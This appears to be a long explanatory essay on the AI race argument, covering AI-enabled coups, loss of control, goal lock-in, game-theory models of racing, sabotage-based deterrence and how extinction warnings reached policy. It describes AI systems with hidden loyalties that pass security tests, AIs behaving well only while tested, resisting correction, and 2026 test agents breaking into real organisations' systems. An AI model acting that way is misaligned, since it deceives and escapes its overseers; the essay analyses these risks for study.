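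In an appendix to his Forethought essay on outgrowing the world, Davidson calls it unlikely but "strikingly plausible" that a single company could outgrow everyone else. In his scenario, the company would first automate AI research and pull ahead of its competitors. It could then protect its lead by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging other laboratories. While it held its monopoly, it would fight antitrust cases and try to make the government too dependent on its services to interfere.

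Before its monopoly ended, the company would still have to build more factories than everyone else owned. Davidson points out that a company, because it has one management, would find it easier than a country to refuse sales that helped others catch up. But factories can make weapons, so a government would have strong reasons to step in long before a company owned most of the world's factories. A company that wanted to rule would probably do better to take over its government, as Kokotajlo expected.

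### Coups that need very few people

People who seize power have always needed help. Hardline Soviet officials tried to take over in Moscow in August 1991 but failed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could remove the protection that such refusals provide, even in established democracies.

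A head of government or a general could take over by replacing soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed only that person. The people who build AI could also give it a secret loyalty to themselves. Military robots with this loyalty might pass every security test and join a coup after the army had deployed them. Or a few executives or officials could keep the best AI to themselves and use it for planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design until they were strong enough to take over.

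The report recommends that companies make and enforce rules against such misuse, inspect their models for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several independent groups. It recommends that governments set principles for their own use of AI and oversee the leading developers more closely. It also recommends that they buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier, so that a secret loyalty in one company's AI couldn't spread through the whole army.

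These precautions are sensible, but some would be hard to carry out. Inspectors can't read a model's loyalties directly from its weights, so they might miss one that its makers had hidden well. An AI ordered not to help with coups would also have to recognise one, and if a president declares an emergency and asks for robots to guard the legislature, the request might be legal. Giving more groups access to the best models also gives spies more places to steal them from.

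The race argument makes the problem worse. A government that merged its laboratories into one secret project to beat a rival country would depend on a single AI supplier, with few people overseeing the project. It might win the race and then lose control of its own AI to a handful of the project's leaders. But the methods in the report mostly require AI that can do the work of soldiers, officials or top strategists, and governments would have to choose to give it those jobs. If armies adopt AI as slowly as most firms have, there will be time to put some of the safeguards in place.

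Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, draws a different conclusion from the danger of concentrated power. In an August 2026 essay that Giella quotes, he wrote that the best path was "delivering superintelligence to everyone". Wide access would make it harder for a few people to keep the best AI for themselves, but it would also give more people dangerous abilities. If everyone reached their superintelligence through Meta's servers, the company, in which Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes, could change it or take it away.

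A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *AI-enabled coups*, raises another problem for anyone planning such a coup. The plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them, and they couldn't easily use people to control it while it did so. An AI that wanted power for itself would have an ideal opportunity to take it. If the AI took over a country and then handed it to the plotters, that would at least be evidence that its makers had learned to control the AI.

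### Would the winner control the AI?

In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He wanted OpenAI to adopt a "better red than dead" outlook, after the Cold War slogan that living under communism would be better than dying in a nuclear war. OpenAI should be willing to lose if the alternative was to destroy the world in a close race. In the same email he planned to expand to 900 people by the end of 2020, and he believed OpenAI was on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. That was optimistic, since in late 2026 the head of AI at one of its competitors still couldn't imagine how people would control a superintelligence.

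The main reason for concern is that developers shape an AI's goals only indirectly, by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well in training, and many different goals could lead to the same scores. An AI rewarded for satisfying customers might instead learn to get them to say they are satisfied. Tests can catch some of these mistakes, but they show only how the AI behaves in situations similar to the tests. An AI that could recognise a test might also behave well until it was over.

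Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more money and computing power, and harder to achieve after someone has switched you off. An AI with the wrong goal would therefore have a reason to gain resources and resist correction. A weak AI couldn't do much of either, but a superintelligence might succeed, and its makers would struggle to check plans they couldn't understand. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that people should "close the gates" to AGI and superintelligence and build other kinds of AI instead.

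The claim that whoever controls AI controls the future requires an AI strong enough to overpower every other government and obedient enough to take orders from its own. A serious objection is that an AI able to disable Russia's nuclear forces could probably also get past the security team at the company that made it. Defenders of the claim can reply that an AI able to disobey would not necessarily want to, just as a missile can destroy a city but has no goals of its own.

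Another reason for optimism is that AI learns from a vast amount of human writing, so it may pick up roughly the values people want it to have. Developers can also use weaker models they trust to watch stronger ones, and learn from each model's failures before building the next. But all of this takes time, and the typical leading model has stayed ahead for only about seven weeks. A company that expects a competitor to pass it next month has a strong incentive to test less.

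Developers have already lost control of AI agents for short periods. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents being tested for hacking ability had broken into real organisations' systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated one attack and reported in August that it seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored. These incidents show that developers can't yet rely on instructions and supposedly sealed environments to keep agents within limits, and that a company may discover a breach only afterwards.

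These incidents are much weaker evidence about superintelligence. The tests were about hacking, so the agents were doing a version of what their makers had asked, and people could still shut them down. But a year without incidents wouldn't have been very reassuring either, because an AI that can't escape human control may behave quite differently from one that can.

As head of Scale AI, Alexandr Wang told President Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America must win the AI war. Less than two years later, on 22 November 2026, Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in a post that superintelligence "is arriving" and that what humanity did in the next year would have great consequences, as TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reports. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive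 self-improvement", in which AI keeps improving itself without limits, or of a superintelligence a thousand times as capable as they are. He wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI" and criticised the industry for treating superintelligence as inevitable.

Two days before the post, the mathematician Levent Alpoge had announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's Claude. Giella wrote on 23 November that nobody had checked it. The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* reported that the proof had passed several computer checks and that, according to Scientific American, independent mathematicians thought it almost certainly valid. Wang argued that AI research is far less demanding than proving the Riemann Hypothesis, so AI would probably automate that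 research too.

If the proof is right, it is impressive evidence for premise 1, but we learn little from it about whether AI will obey. Mathematicians can also check a proof without building anything, while AI research needs experiments that take chips and time. Wang also has a commercial interest. He said that Zuckerberg had called on all laboratories to devote most of their computing power to customers instead of self-improvement, a rule that might suit a company with billions of users. The Free Press Journal notes that Wang didn't say whether Meta was itself on the "default path" he wanted the industry to leave. Still, his conclusion is awkward for someone whose job is to build superintelligence, and if he is right, winning the race wouldn't give anyone control.

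### Keeping the same goals for a million years

Even if someone gained control, premise 2 would require that control to last. Karnofsky relied on the idea that it could last in his series on the most important century, and later listed this idea among the series' weakest points. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". He had no detailed technical report to support it, though he had linked to informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel.

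Riedel then developed the argument with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022). They argue that AGI would make it possible to build an institution that pursued the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They claim only that this is feasible, not that it is likely.

The institution would first have to preserve its goals exactly. Written constitutions don't do this very well, and judges still argue about what the US Constitution meant in 1787. An AI that understood what the institution's founders wanted could answer questions about cases they had never considered, and computers can store such an AI without losing any of it. Suppose each copy of a single bit, a 0 or a 1, has a 1% chance of flipping every year, and once a year a machine corrects any copy that disagrees with the majority. With three copies, the chance of losing the bit is about 0.03%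 a year. With 21, the chance of losing it over a trillion years is about 1 in 30,000.

The institution would also need staff who kept working toward those goals. Human officials change their minds and eventually die, and their successors have ideas of their own. AI officials wouldn't have to die, and the institution could compare them with the stored original, restart any that had changed, and have many copies monitor one another.

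Finally, it would have to survive enemies and natural disasters. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suppose that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and give it the means to defend itself. It could then prevent rebellions and spread out so that no natural disaster could destroy all of it.

Engineers already know how to store information reliably, but nobody has solved the technical problem of making a superintelligent AI faithfully pursue a chosen goal. Getting most of the world's powers to agree, or conquering those that don't, is a political problem, and better computers don't guarantee success. Lock-in needn't mean tyranny, since the same methods could preserve a ban on slavery. But a permanent rule is dangerous even when the people who make it mean well, because they might be as wrong about something as people were in 1600.

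Rebellion would be harder if AI did the work of soldiers and police, for the same reasons that a coup would be easier. The greater danger to the institution might come from its own AI. The calculation with 21 copies assumes that they fail independently, but copies of the same mind share the same flaws. If one misunderstood its goal in a new situation, the others would probably make the same mistake, so the majority would be wrong.

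Preventing drift also creates problems. An AI official from the year 2040 that had to rule on a dispute in the year 50,000 would first need to learn roughly 48,000 years of science and history, which might change its views. If the institution kept restarting its officials to prevent this, they would understand the world less and less well. The institution could ask the stored original to approve each change, but many small changes, each reasonable, might still add up to a different goal.

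Rivals are the simplest obstacle to control by one country. As long as two countries can destroy each other, neither can impose its values on the whole world, although they could agree to share power and preserve that arrangement.

The record of past empires suggests that permanent control would be hard to achieve. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an institution needs an annual risk of collapse of no more than about one in 1.4 million. An empire that could expect to last 500 years would have an annual risk nearly 3,000 times as high. This history doesn't prove that an institution run by AI would fail, because the people who ran those empires were mortal and couldn't be copied. But the institution would have to be far more stable than any previous government to last that long.

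The doubts are weaker for shorter periods. A regime has an even chance of lasting 200 years if its annual risk of losing power is about one in 290, and some dynasties lasted that long without AI. A ruler whose soldiers couldn't mutiny and whose officials never died might last considerably longer. Control lasting for centuries would be enough for the control claim, though not for premise 2.

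## If the stakes are that high, should states race, restrain themselves or share?

Premise 6 of the race argument is that one's own side must win. People who accept most of the other five premises still give governments conflicting advice. Some want their country and its allies to build superintelligence first. Others want states to threaten to sabotage anyone who tries to build it alone. Still others want nobody to build it yet, or want everyone to build it together. They agree that the stakes are enormous but disagree about how likely a hurried project is to end in disaster, how bad losing would be, and whether governments can check what their rivals are doing.

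### A lead to spend on safety

The most detailed case for winning the race is Leopold Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). OpenAI had dismissed him that April after he raised concerns about its security. He then founded an AI investment fund that manages more than $1.5 billion, according to Aalborg University.

Aschenbrenner's main illustration is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that pace, a lead of two or three years would match the coalition's.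 He thinks a state with such a lead could probably defeat nuclear deterrence too, for example by finding submarines or by sending millions of mouse-sized drones to sabotage launchers.

Iraq had no nuclear weapons, though. The coalition also had its stealth aircraft and guided bombs before the war began, whereas a country two years ahead in research would still have to build its new weapons.

Aschenbrenner also wants a lead for the sake of safety. In the middle of an intelligence explosion, a government might need to stop for six months to make sure it could control its AI. It could do that with a two-year lead, but if the lead were only two months it would almost certainly rush ahead. The United States' lead over China has averaged about seven months since 2023, so a six-month pause would use up nearly all of it. The American companies would also have to pause together, because the leading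 one has usually been only weeks ahead of the next.

Aschenbrenner calls the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that arms control worked in the 1980s because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building some more would have gained either side little, whereas cheating on an AI treaty might give a country a decisive lead within months. He would therefore wait until America was clearly going to win and then offer China a deal. America would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous AI. But China would have to trust a promise that nobody could enforce any longer. It might prefer to attack while it still could, and Aschenbrenner himself expects the incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous".

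He prefers a democratic winner because, he writes, he doesn't know what the right values are, and free societies can correct their mistakes. A dictator with an obedient robot army could make his mistakes permanent. This is a good reason to fear a dictator's victory more than a democracy's, but it is also a reason to worry about an American victory, since the robots would be just as obedient to a president who wanted to stay in office.

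Aschenbrenner's forecasts have so far been more accurate on technology than on politics. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds him more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions, and notes that commercial deals and looser export controls don't fit the security effort Aschenbrenner expected from Washington.

In a July 2024 *Washington Post* article, Sam Altman argued that America and its allies should win the AI race. He described a choice between a world in which they spread AI's benefits and one in which authoritarian states use AI to expand their power, and wrote that "there is no third option", as Ma (2024) reported in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat ‘authoritarian AI’*. He quoted Putin's remark about ruling the world as evidence of the danger. Altman wanted an American-led coalition with better security, many more data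 centres and power plants, a common policy on exports and foreign investment, and new bodies to set global norms. Much of this would help his company, OpenAI, which needs data centres and power plants. His two options leave out a world in which rival states agree to wait or share control.

Dario Amodei proposed a similar coalition of democracies in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). The coalition would gain a lead in AI by securing its own supply of chips and keeping chips from adversaries. It would use that lead to achieve military superiority, and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it.

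In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei warns that if only one country's military had the equivalent of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", the others would be like mice at war with humans. He thinks it essential that an autocracy doesn't get there first, because AI that designs better AI could give the leader a runaway advantage. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first on his list of threats, but democratic governments second and AI companies such as his own fourth. He wants democracies to rule out using AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home.

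Amodei considers stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argues that the method for building it is simple, and he expects the autocracies would carry on if the democracies stopped. He would instead deny China chips for a few years and use the time gained to build AI more carefully. Aschenbrenner would have the American government take over the leading laboratories, whereas Amodei would rely on common rules to keep companies in the democracies from racing one another. But his plan would work only if China stayed behind for as long as the democracies needed and tolerated being held back.

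Amodei thinks China wouldn't agree to stop, mainly because nobody could enforce the agreement. On LessWrong, a reader of his essay asked how he knew rivals would refuse if a coalition seriously bargained for a slowdown. Other critics doubt his motives. The Decoder reported that some accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, and that others point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon. By September 2026 Amodei was more open to slowing down, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* he called for companies to coordinate their pace and for global cooperation.

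### How much safety does a lead buy?

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, gives a mathematical version of the idea that a team with a lead can take more precautions. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, set by chance, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, teams don't mind who wins safely, and if e is 1, they consider a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

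Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. That is worth doing if s − Δ, the value of a risky victory, is greater than s(1 − e), the value of letting the leader win. The most safety that the leader can afford without tempting the follower to overtake is therefore

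s = Δ / e

or 1 if the lead is larger than e. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, safety is 0.25, which means a 75% chance of disaster. Doubling the lead raises safety to 0.5, but so does halving the enmity. Aschenbrenner and Amodei want to increase the lead. If China sees their plans as a bid to dominate it, they could increase the enmity too and lose some of the safety they had gained.

The race becomes more dangerous when there are more teams, and also when teams know more about each other's capabilities. Suppose each of n teams knows only that every team's capability, including its own, is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ. Each then chooses a safety level of s = μ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1. If μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose 0.5, and five teams each choose 0.2. But if the two teams can see each other's capabilities, average safety falls from 0.5 to a third, because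 the leader is often only just ahead and could lose its lead by being more careful.

The model doesn't show that inspections would be harmful. Its teams learn how capable their rivals are, but they can't promise to take precautions and let someone check, and they can't decide not to build the AI.

### Racing against a racer

A simpler game includes that option. Two countries each decide whether to race or hold back, with payoffs invented for illustration. If both hold back, each gets 6. If only one races, it has time to be careful and gets 10, while the other gets 0. If both race, either might win, so each can expect 5, unless their haste causes a catastrophe. That happens with probability p and leaves both with −20 instead.

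| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | You 6, rival 6 | You 0, rival 10 |
| **You race** | You 10, rival 0 | 5 − 25p each |

The figure in the last box is 5(1 − p) − 20p, which simplifies to 5 − 25p.

If your rival holds back, you do better by racing, since 10 is more than 6. If your rival races, you do better by racing only if 5 − 25p is more than 0, which means p must be below 0.2. When p is 0.1, racing is better whatever the rival does, so both countries race and get 2.5 each, although they would have got 6 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

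When p is 0.3, racing against a rival that also races is worth −2.5, so a country does better to give way and get 0. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The greater danger doesn't make the countries cooperate, because each would still like to be the only one racing. A country can achieve that by convincing its rival that it will never give way. A leader's vow that nothing will slow the country down may be such a bluff, but if both countries bluff convincingly, both end up racing.

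Each government also acts on its own estimate of p. If one puts it at 5% and the other at 30%, the first will race whatever the second does, and the second should give way. The first then gets its payoff of 10, but if its estimate was too low and the second refuses to give way, the result is a catastrophe.

The dispute over p is about how hard it would be to control AI built in a hurry. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, would put it far above 0.2. They write that if people let AI systems take over AI research at full speed, losing control is "highly likely and the default". They recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million risk of igniting the atmosphere, and they fear that officials in an AI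 race would accept a risk of more than 10%. Aschenbrenner also expects extreme risks, but he thinks that a country with a long enough lead could manage them.

The 0 represents losing to the other country, and a lower number makes racing more attractive. If losing is worth −10 and the other country races, racing is the better reply until p reaches 0.6. If losing is worth −20, as bad as the catastrophe, racing is better at any p below 1. The Cold War slogan "better dead than red" expresses this outlook, the reverse of the one Greg Brockman wanted OpenAI to adopt. Amodei's fear of a "global totalitarian dictatorship" is a reason to put the number very low. Chinese leaders may rate an American victory just as low.

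How much risk of catastrophe a government should accept to win the race depends on premises 3 and 4. If the winner's lead would last only a few years, or the loser could still defend itself with nuclear weapons, losing might mean only lower income and less influence. Taking a 30% risk of catastrophe to avoid that would be a terrible mistake.

### If racing alone is dangerous too

The case for racing assumes that a country would keep control of the AI it builds. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues that the plan for a coalition of democracies is against America's own security interests, whatever one thinks of its ethics. Aguirre, another of the institute's founders, argues that AGI would "absorb and seek power rather than grant it". He defines AGI as AI that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the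 level of the most capable people. He thinks people couldn't reliably control such a system, even if no rival was close behind when they built it.

Let q be the probability that a country racing alone causes the same catastrophe. Racing alone is then worth 10 − 30q, which is less than 6 if q is above about 13%. But a country that holds back while its rival races is also in danger, and can expect −20q. At a q of 15% and a p of 25%, the four outcomes are as follows:

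| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | You 6, rival 6 | You −3, rival 5.5 |
| **You race** | You 5.5, rival −3 | −1.25 each |

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a "trust dilemma" describes superintelligence better than a prisoner's dilemma does. In a trust dilemma, each country does better by holding back if its rival does, and by racing if its rival does, so they race only if they don't trust each other. Katzke and Futerman start from two assumptions that people use to justify racing: superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and states want to survive. If both are true, they argue, a race makes war more likely, because rivals won't wait to be defeated. It also makes losing control of the AI more likely, and threatens the winning country's democracy by concentrating so much power.

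Their conclusion depends on governments believing that q is high. An official who thinks careful engineers could get q down to 2% faces the first game again, with a payoff of about 9.4 for racing alone, and so has a strong reason to cheat.

Even in a trust dilemma, each side needs to know that the other is holding back. Aguirre wants governments to track the computing power companies use, and to set hard limits on how much can go into training an AI and how fast the finished AI can run. Only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, so he thinks governments could enforce the limits through those companies and through security features in the chips. Developers of the most autonomous, general and capable systems would be strictly liable for any harm. Less dangerous tools, such as those for medicine or research, would face lighter rules. A country could start with oversight and liability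 at home and negotiate the international limits later. He admits that the political will is missing, and expects that if it comes in time, it will be because people realise what companies are building.

Charles Ferguson (2026) argues in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* that this kind of agreement is unlikely to work. He says that software and training data are easy to hide or falsify, and that no major power would let a rival inspect its best AI, because the inspectors would be perfectly placed to spy. He adds that chips, drone designs and open models have already spread widely. Ferguson is a technology investor who discloses stakes in Nvidia and many AI startups, so a limit on computing power could cost him money.

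Ferguson and Aguirre are partly writing about different things. Ferguson is probably right that nobody could verify a ban on AI weapons, since a small drone can run a small model. Aguirre wants to limit the largest training projects, which are much harder to hide because they need huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity. But as methods improve, companies can reach the same level of ability with fewer chips, so the limit would have to keep falling and inspectors would have to find ever smaller sites.

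A leader that holds back alone might also lose less than the first table implies, because a follower that depends on copying would slow down too. That would give both governments some time to negotiate, though it wouldn't stop China from eventually taking the lead.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a high risk of losing control, as Aguirre does, but they don't trust a treaty to prevent it. Armed forces want some of the abilities that a treaty would forbid, such as hacking, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They also reject a single American "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence, which a congressional commission had recommended, because satellites could detect it and China wouldn't wait for America either to dominate it or to lose control of the AI.

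They think that this fear already deters states from trying to win outright. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival making a bid for superintelligence could respond in increasingly aggressive ways:

1. Spies read the developers' messages and find out what they are building.
2. Hackers or bribed employees secretly spoil the training, for example by corrupting data or making chips fail more often.
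3. Open cyberattacks shut down data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy the buildings.
5. The state threatens other targets or goes to war.

Defending against all of this would be hard. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and an employee could still betray it. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to build underground data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. They also want states to put data centres far from cities, make clear what would provoke an attack, and let inspectors distinguish a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary AI service. The inspectors might be AI systems that report only whether a site is following the rules, to avoid revealing secrets.

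In the first game, the threat of sabotage reduces the expected payoff from racing alone, which would otherwise be 10. Suppose successful sabotage leaves a country that races alone with nothing. If sabotage has more than a 40% chance of succeeding, racing alone is worth less than 6 on average, and the country does better by holding back. The threat deters the country only if the country believes it.

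The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, doubts that the threat of sabotage would deter states from racing to build superintelligence. For deterrence to work, each government would have to be confident that its rivals took superintelligence seriously, would notice an attempt to build it, and would risk war to stop it. North Korea bet correctly that nobody would go far enough to stop it from getting nuclear weapons, which were much easier to recognise than a computer program on the verge of superintelligence. Mowshowitz also expects sabotage to get harder as AI systems take over the work of checking for errors. Sabotage might delay a project by only a few months, and if that made racing only slightly less rewarding, even the certainty of being sabotaged wouldn't deter anyone.

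Secret sabotage has another weakness as a deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training often goes wrong for ordinary reasons, which makes an attack easier to disguise. But a government that thinks its project has had bad luck will try again. Once governments expect sabotage, they may also blame a rival for an accident and retaliate.

Mowshowitz still thinks that governments should develop the ability to run such a system in case they need it. The threat might be most useful for getting inspectors in, since a country that fears an attack has a reason to show that it isn't provoking one. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades, and in practice their plan may be closer to a treaty than their criticism of treaties suggests.

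### Building it together

If rival countries built advanced AI together, each would get more of the benefits than by holding back, and none would need to fear that another would build it first. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis propose one secure international institution as the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would share the benefits and ban such work everywhere else. The paper leaves aside whether governments would agree to this.

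Supporters of a joint project often call it a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva that 12 European states founded in 1954. The comparison is a little misleading, because CERN does no military work and publishes its results. A laboratory for superintelligence would have to keep its results secret, even though some of its staff would come from rival countries.

The Baruch Plan of 1946 is a closer comparison. The United States proposed that an international authority own or control every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with the uranium mines, and that no country be able to veto punishment for cheating. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union, which was building its own bomb, wanted the Americans to disarm first, and the two never agreed. An AI project would face the same problem, because the leading country would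 want to keep its lead until it was sure the others were complying, and they would have little reason to trust it until it gave up that lead.

A joint project would also need to prevent cheating. If it were worth 8 to each member, a country that could gain 10 by secretly racing alone would still be tempted to cheat. Like a single national project, a joint project would also be easier for a small group to seize than several separate projects.

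Sharing the benefits is less ambitious than sharing control, and Aschenbrenner, Altman and Amodei all propose some version of it. It could make a large difference in the first game. If a country that gave way could count on a payoff of 4 instead of 0, it would do better to race against a racing rival only if p was below 4%. But a promise to share is least convincing when the winner no longer needs anyone's help. A country could make its promise more believable by giving something away before it wins, such as data centres on other countries' territory or a vote on how its AI is used.

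Nearly all of these plans also call for better protection against the theft of AI. A country that wants to win needs it to keep its lead, and one that wants to pause needs it so that nobody can steal the AI and continue developing it. But the more a government hides its laboratories, the harder it is for a rival to tell whether it has stopped development.

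## How did warnings of extinction enter government policy?

Most plans to restrain AI depend on governments believing that it could cause a catastrophe. At the start of 2023, hardly any government had said so in public. By November, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union had signed a declaration warning of "catastrophic" harm, and Britain and the United States were setting up institutes to test AI systems for that risk. Philosophers, donors, executives and scientists had warned officials, who adopted some parts of the warning and left out others.

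### From an Oxford institute to Washington

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. At its seminars, philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists discussed how humanity might end. His book *Superintelligence* brought their ideas to a much larger audience in 2014. Elon Musk recommended it that August and warned that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Five months later he promised $10 million to the new Future of Life Institute for AI safety research. Sam Altman praised the book on his blog in 2015, the year he and Musk helped found OpenAI. The warnings about AI had therefore encouraged people to build it as well as to study its dangers.

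Jason Matheny brought these ideas into the American government more directly than almost anyone else. He worked at Bostrom's institute and later ran the research agency of the US intelligence services. In 2019 he founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky had co-founded Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Matheny then advised President Biden's White House on technology, and in 2022 he became head of RAND.

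In October 2023 Matheny, the head of RAND, told an internal meeting that the think tank's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" that the White House was about to issue, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The action was Biden's executive order on AI. Matheny had an obvious reason to tell his staff that their work mattered, and "informed" could mean that officials copied RAND's text or only that they skimmed a briefing.

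Open Philanthropy was also funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, according to a Politico investigation summarised in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023). Open Philanthropy's money came mostly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, was one of the organisations that placed fellows.

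Lazzaro called this influence covert and pointed to Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky had sat on OpenAI's board. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog, argued that fellows shouldn't work on policies in which their funder has an interest. The Washington Examiner reports that he described the arrangement as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". The newspaper adds that Matheny once sat on Horizon's advisory board.

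Horizon presents itself as a nonpartisan source of technical expertise for a government that has too little. Its supporters count the fellows' later careers as a success. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a charity recommendation, reported that everyone who had completed the fellowship had stayed in policy or public service. The recommendation also links to a list of the fellows and their accomplishments, so "covert" seems too strong for the programme today. The practice is not new either, since the American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress since 1973.

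But that association covers every branch of science, whereas Open Philanthropy had a definite view about which risks from AI mattered most. An honest fellow who shared its view might still tell a senator a lot about engineered pandemics and very little about landlords who use software to reject tenants. It is harder to say how much difference this made, because we know who paid the fellows but not what bills would have looked like without them.

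### Two letters and a hearing

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It began with a version of the hinge-of-history claim, that advanced AI "could represent a profound change in the history of life on Earth". The signatories asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and said that unelected technology executives shouldn't make that decision. They cited Bostrom's book and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories wouldn't pause quickly.

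More than 31,000 people signed the letter, but no leading laboratory announced a pause and no government imposed one. Musk signed it while he was setting up his own AI company, xAI.

The letter's less famous demands had more effect. The signatories wanted governments to track highly capable AI systems and large amounts of computing power, help people recognise AI-made content, build up independent auditing, and pay for safety research. Within eight months, the American or British government had started on some version of each. The signatories also wanted developers to be liable for the harm their AI caused, but neither government did much about that.

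Company executives were meanwhile giving politicians similar warnings in person. On 16 May Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that if AI went wrong, it could go "quite wrong", and he proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's 2015 statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then turned to a more familiar concern, suggesting that Altman might have had in mind the effect on jobs.

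Eight days later Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis met the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. His office listed "existential threats" among the risks discussed. In July Amodei told the same Senate subcommittee that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out a biological attack. Officials could act on this warning much more easily than on one about superintelligence, because governments already have laws, agencies and budgets for biological weapons.

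On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit run by Dan Hendrycks, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible.

Unlike the pause letter, the statement contained no demands, so people who wanted to stop building advanced AI could sign it alongside people who were building it as fast as they could. Politicians could also quote it without committing themselves to anything, which made it very useful to them. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read it out in her annual address that September, and Sunak quoted it in a speech on 26 October. He added that the risk wasn't something people needed to lose sleep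 over right now.

### An order to report

Sunak's government had already set up a £100 million taskforce in April, partly to help Britain develop its own AI. In June it chose the investor Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce. He had recently argued in a *Financial Times* essay that companies must slow down the race to "God-like AI". Under Hogarth, the taskforce recruited researchers to test the most capable models for dangerous abilities.

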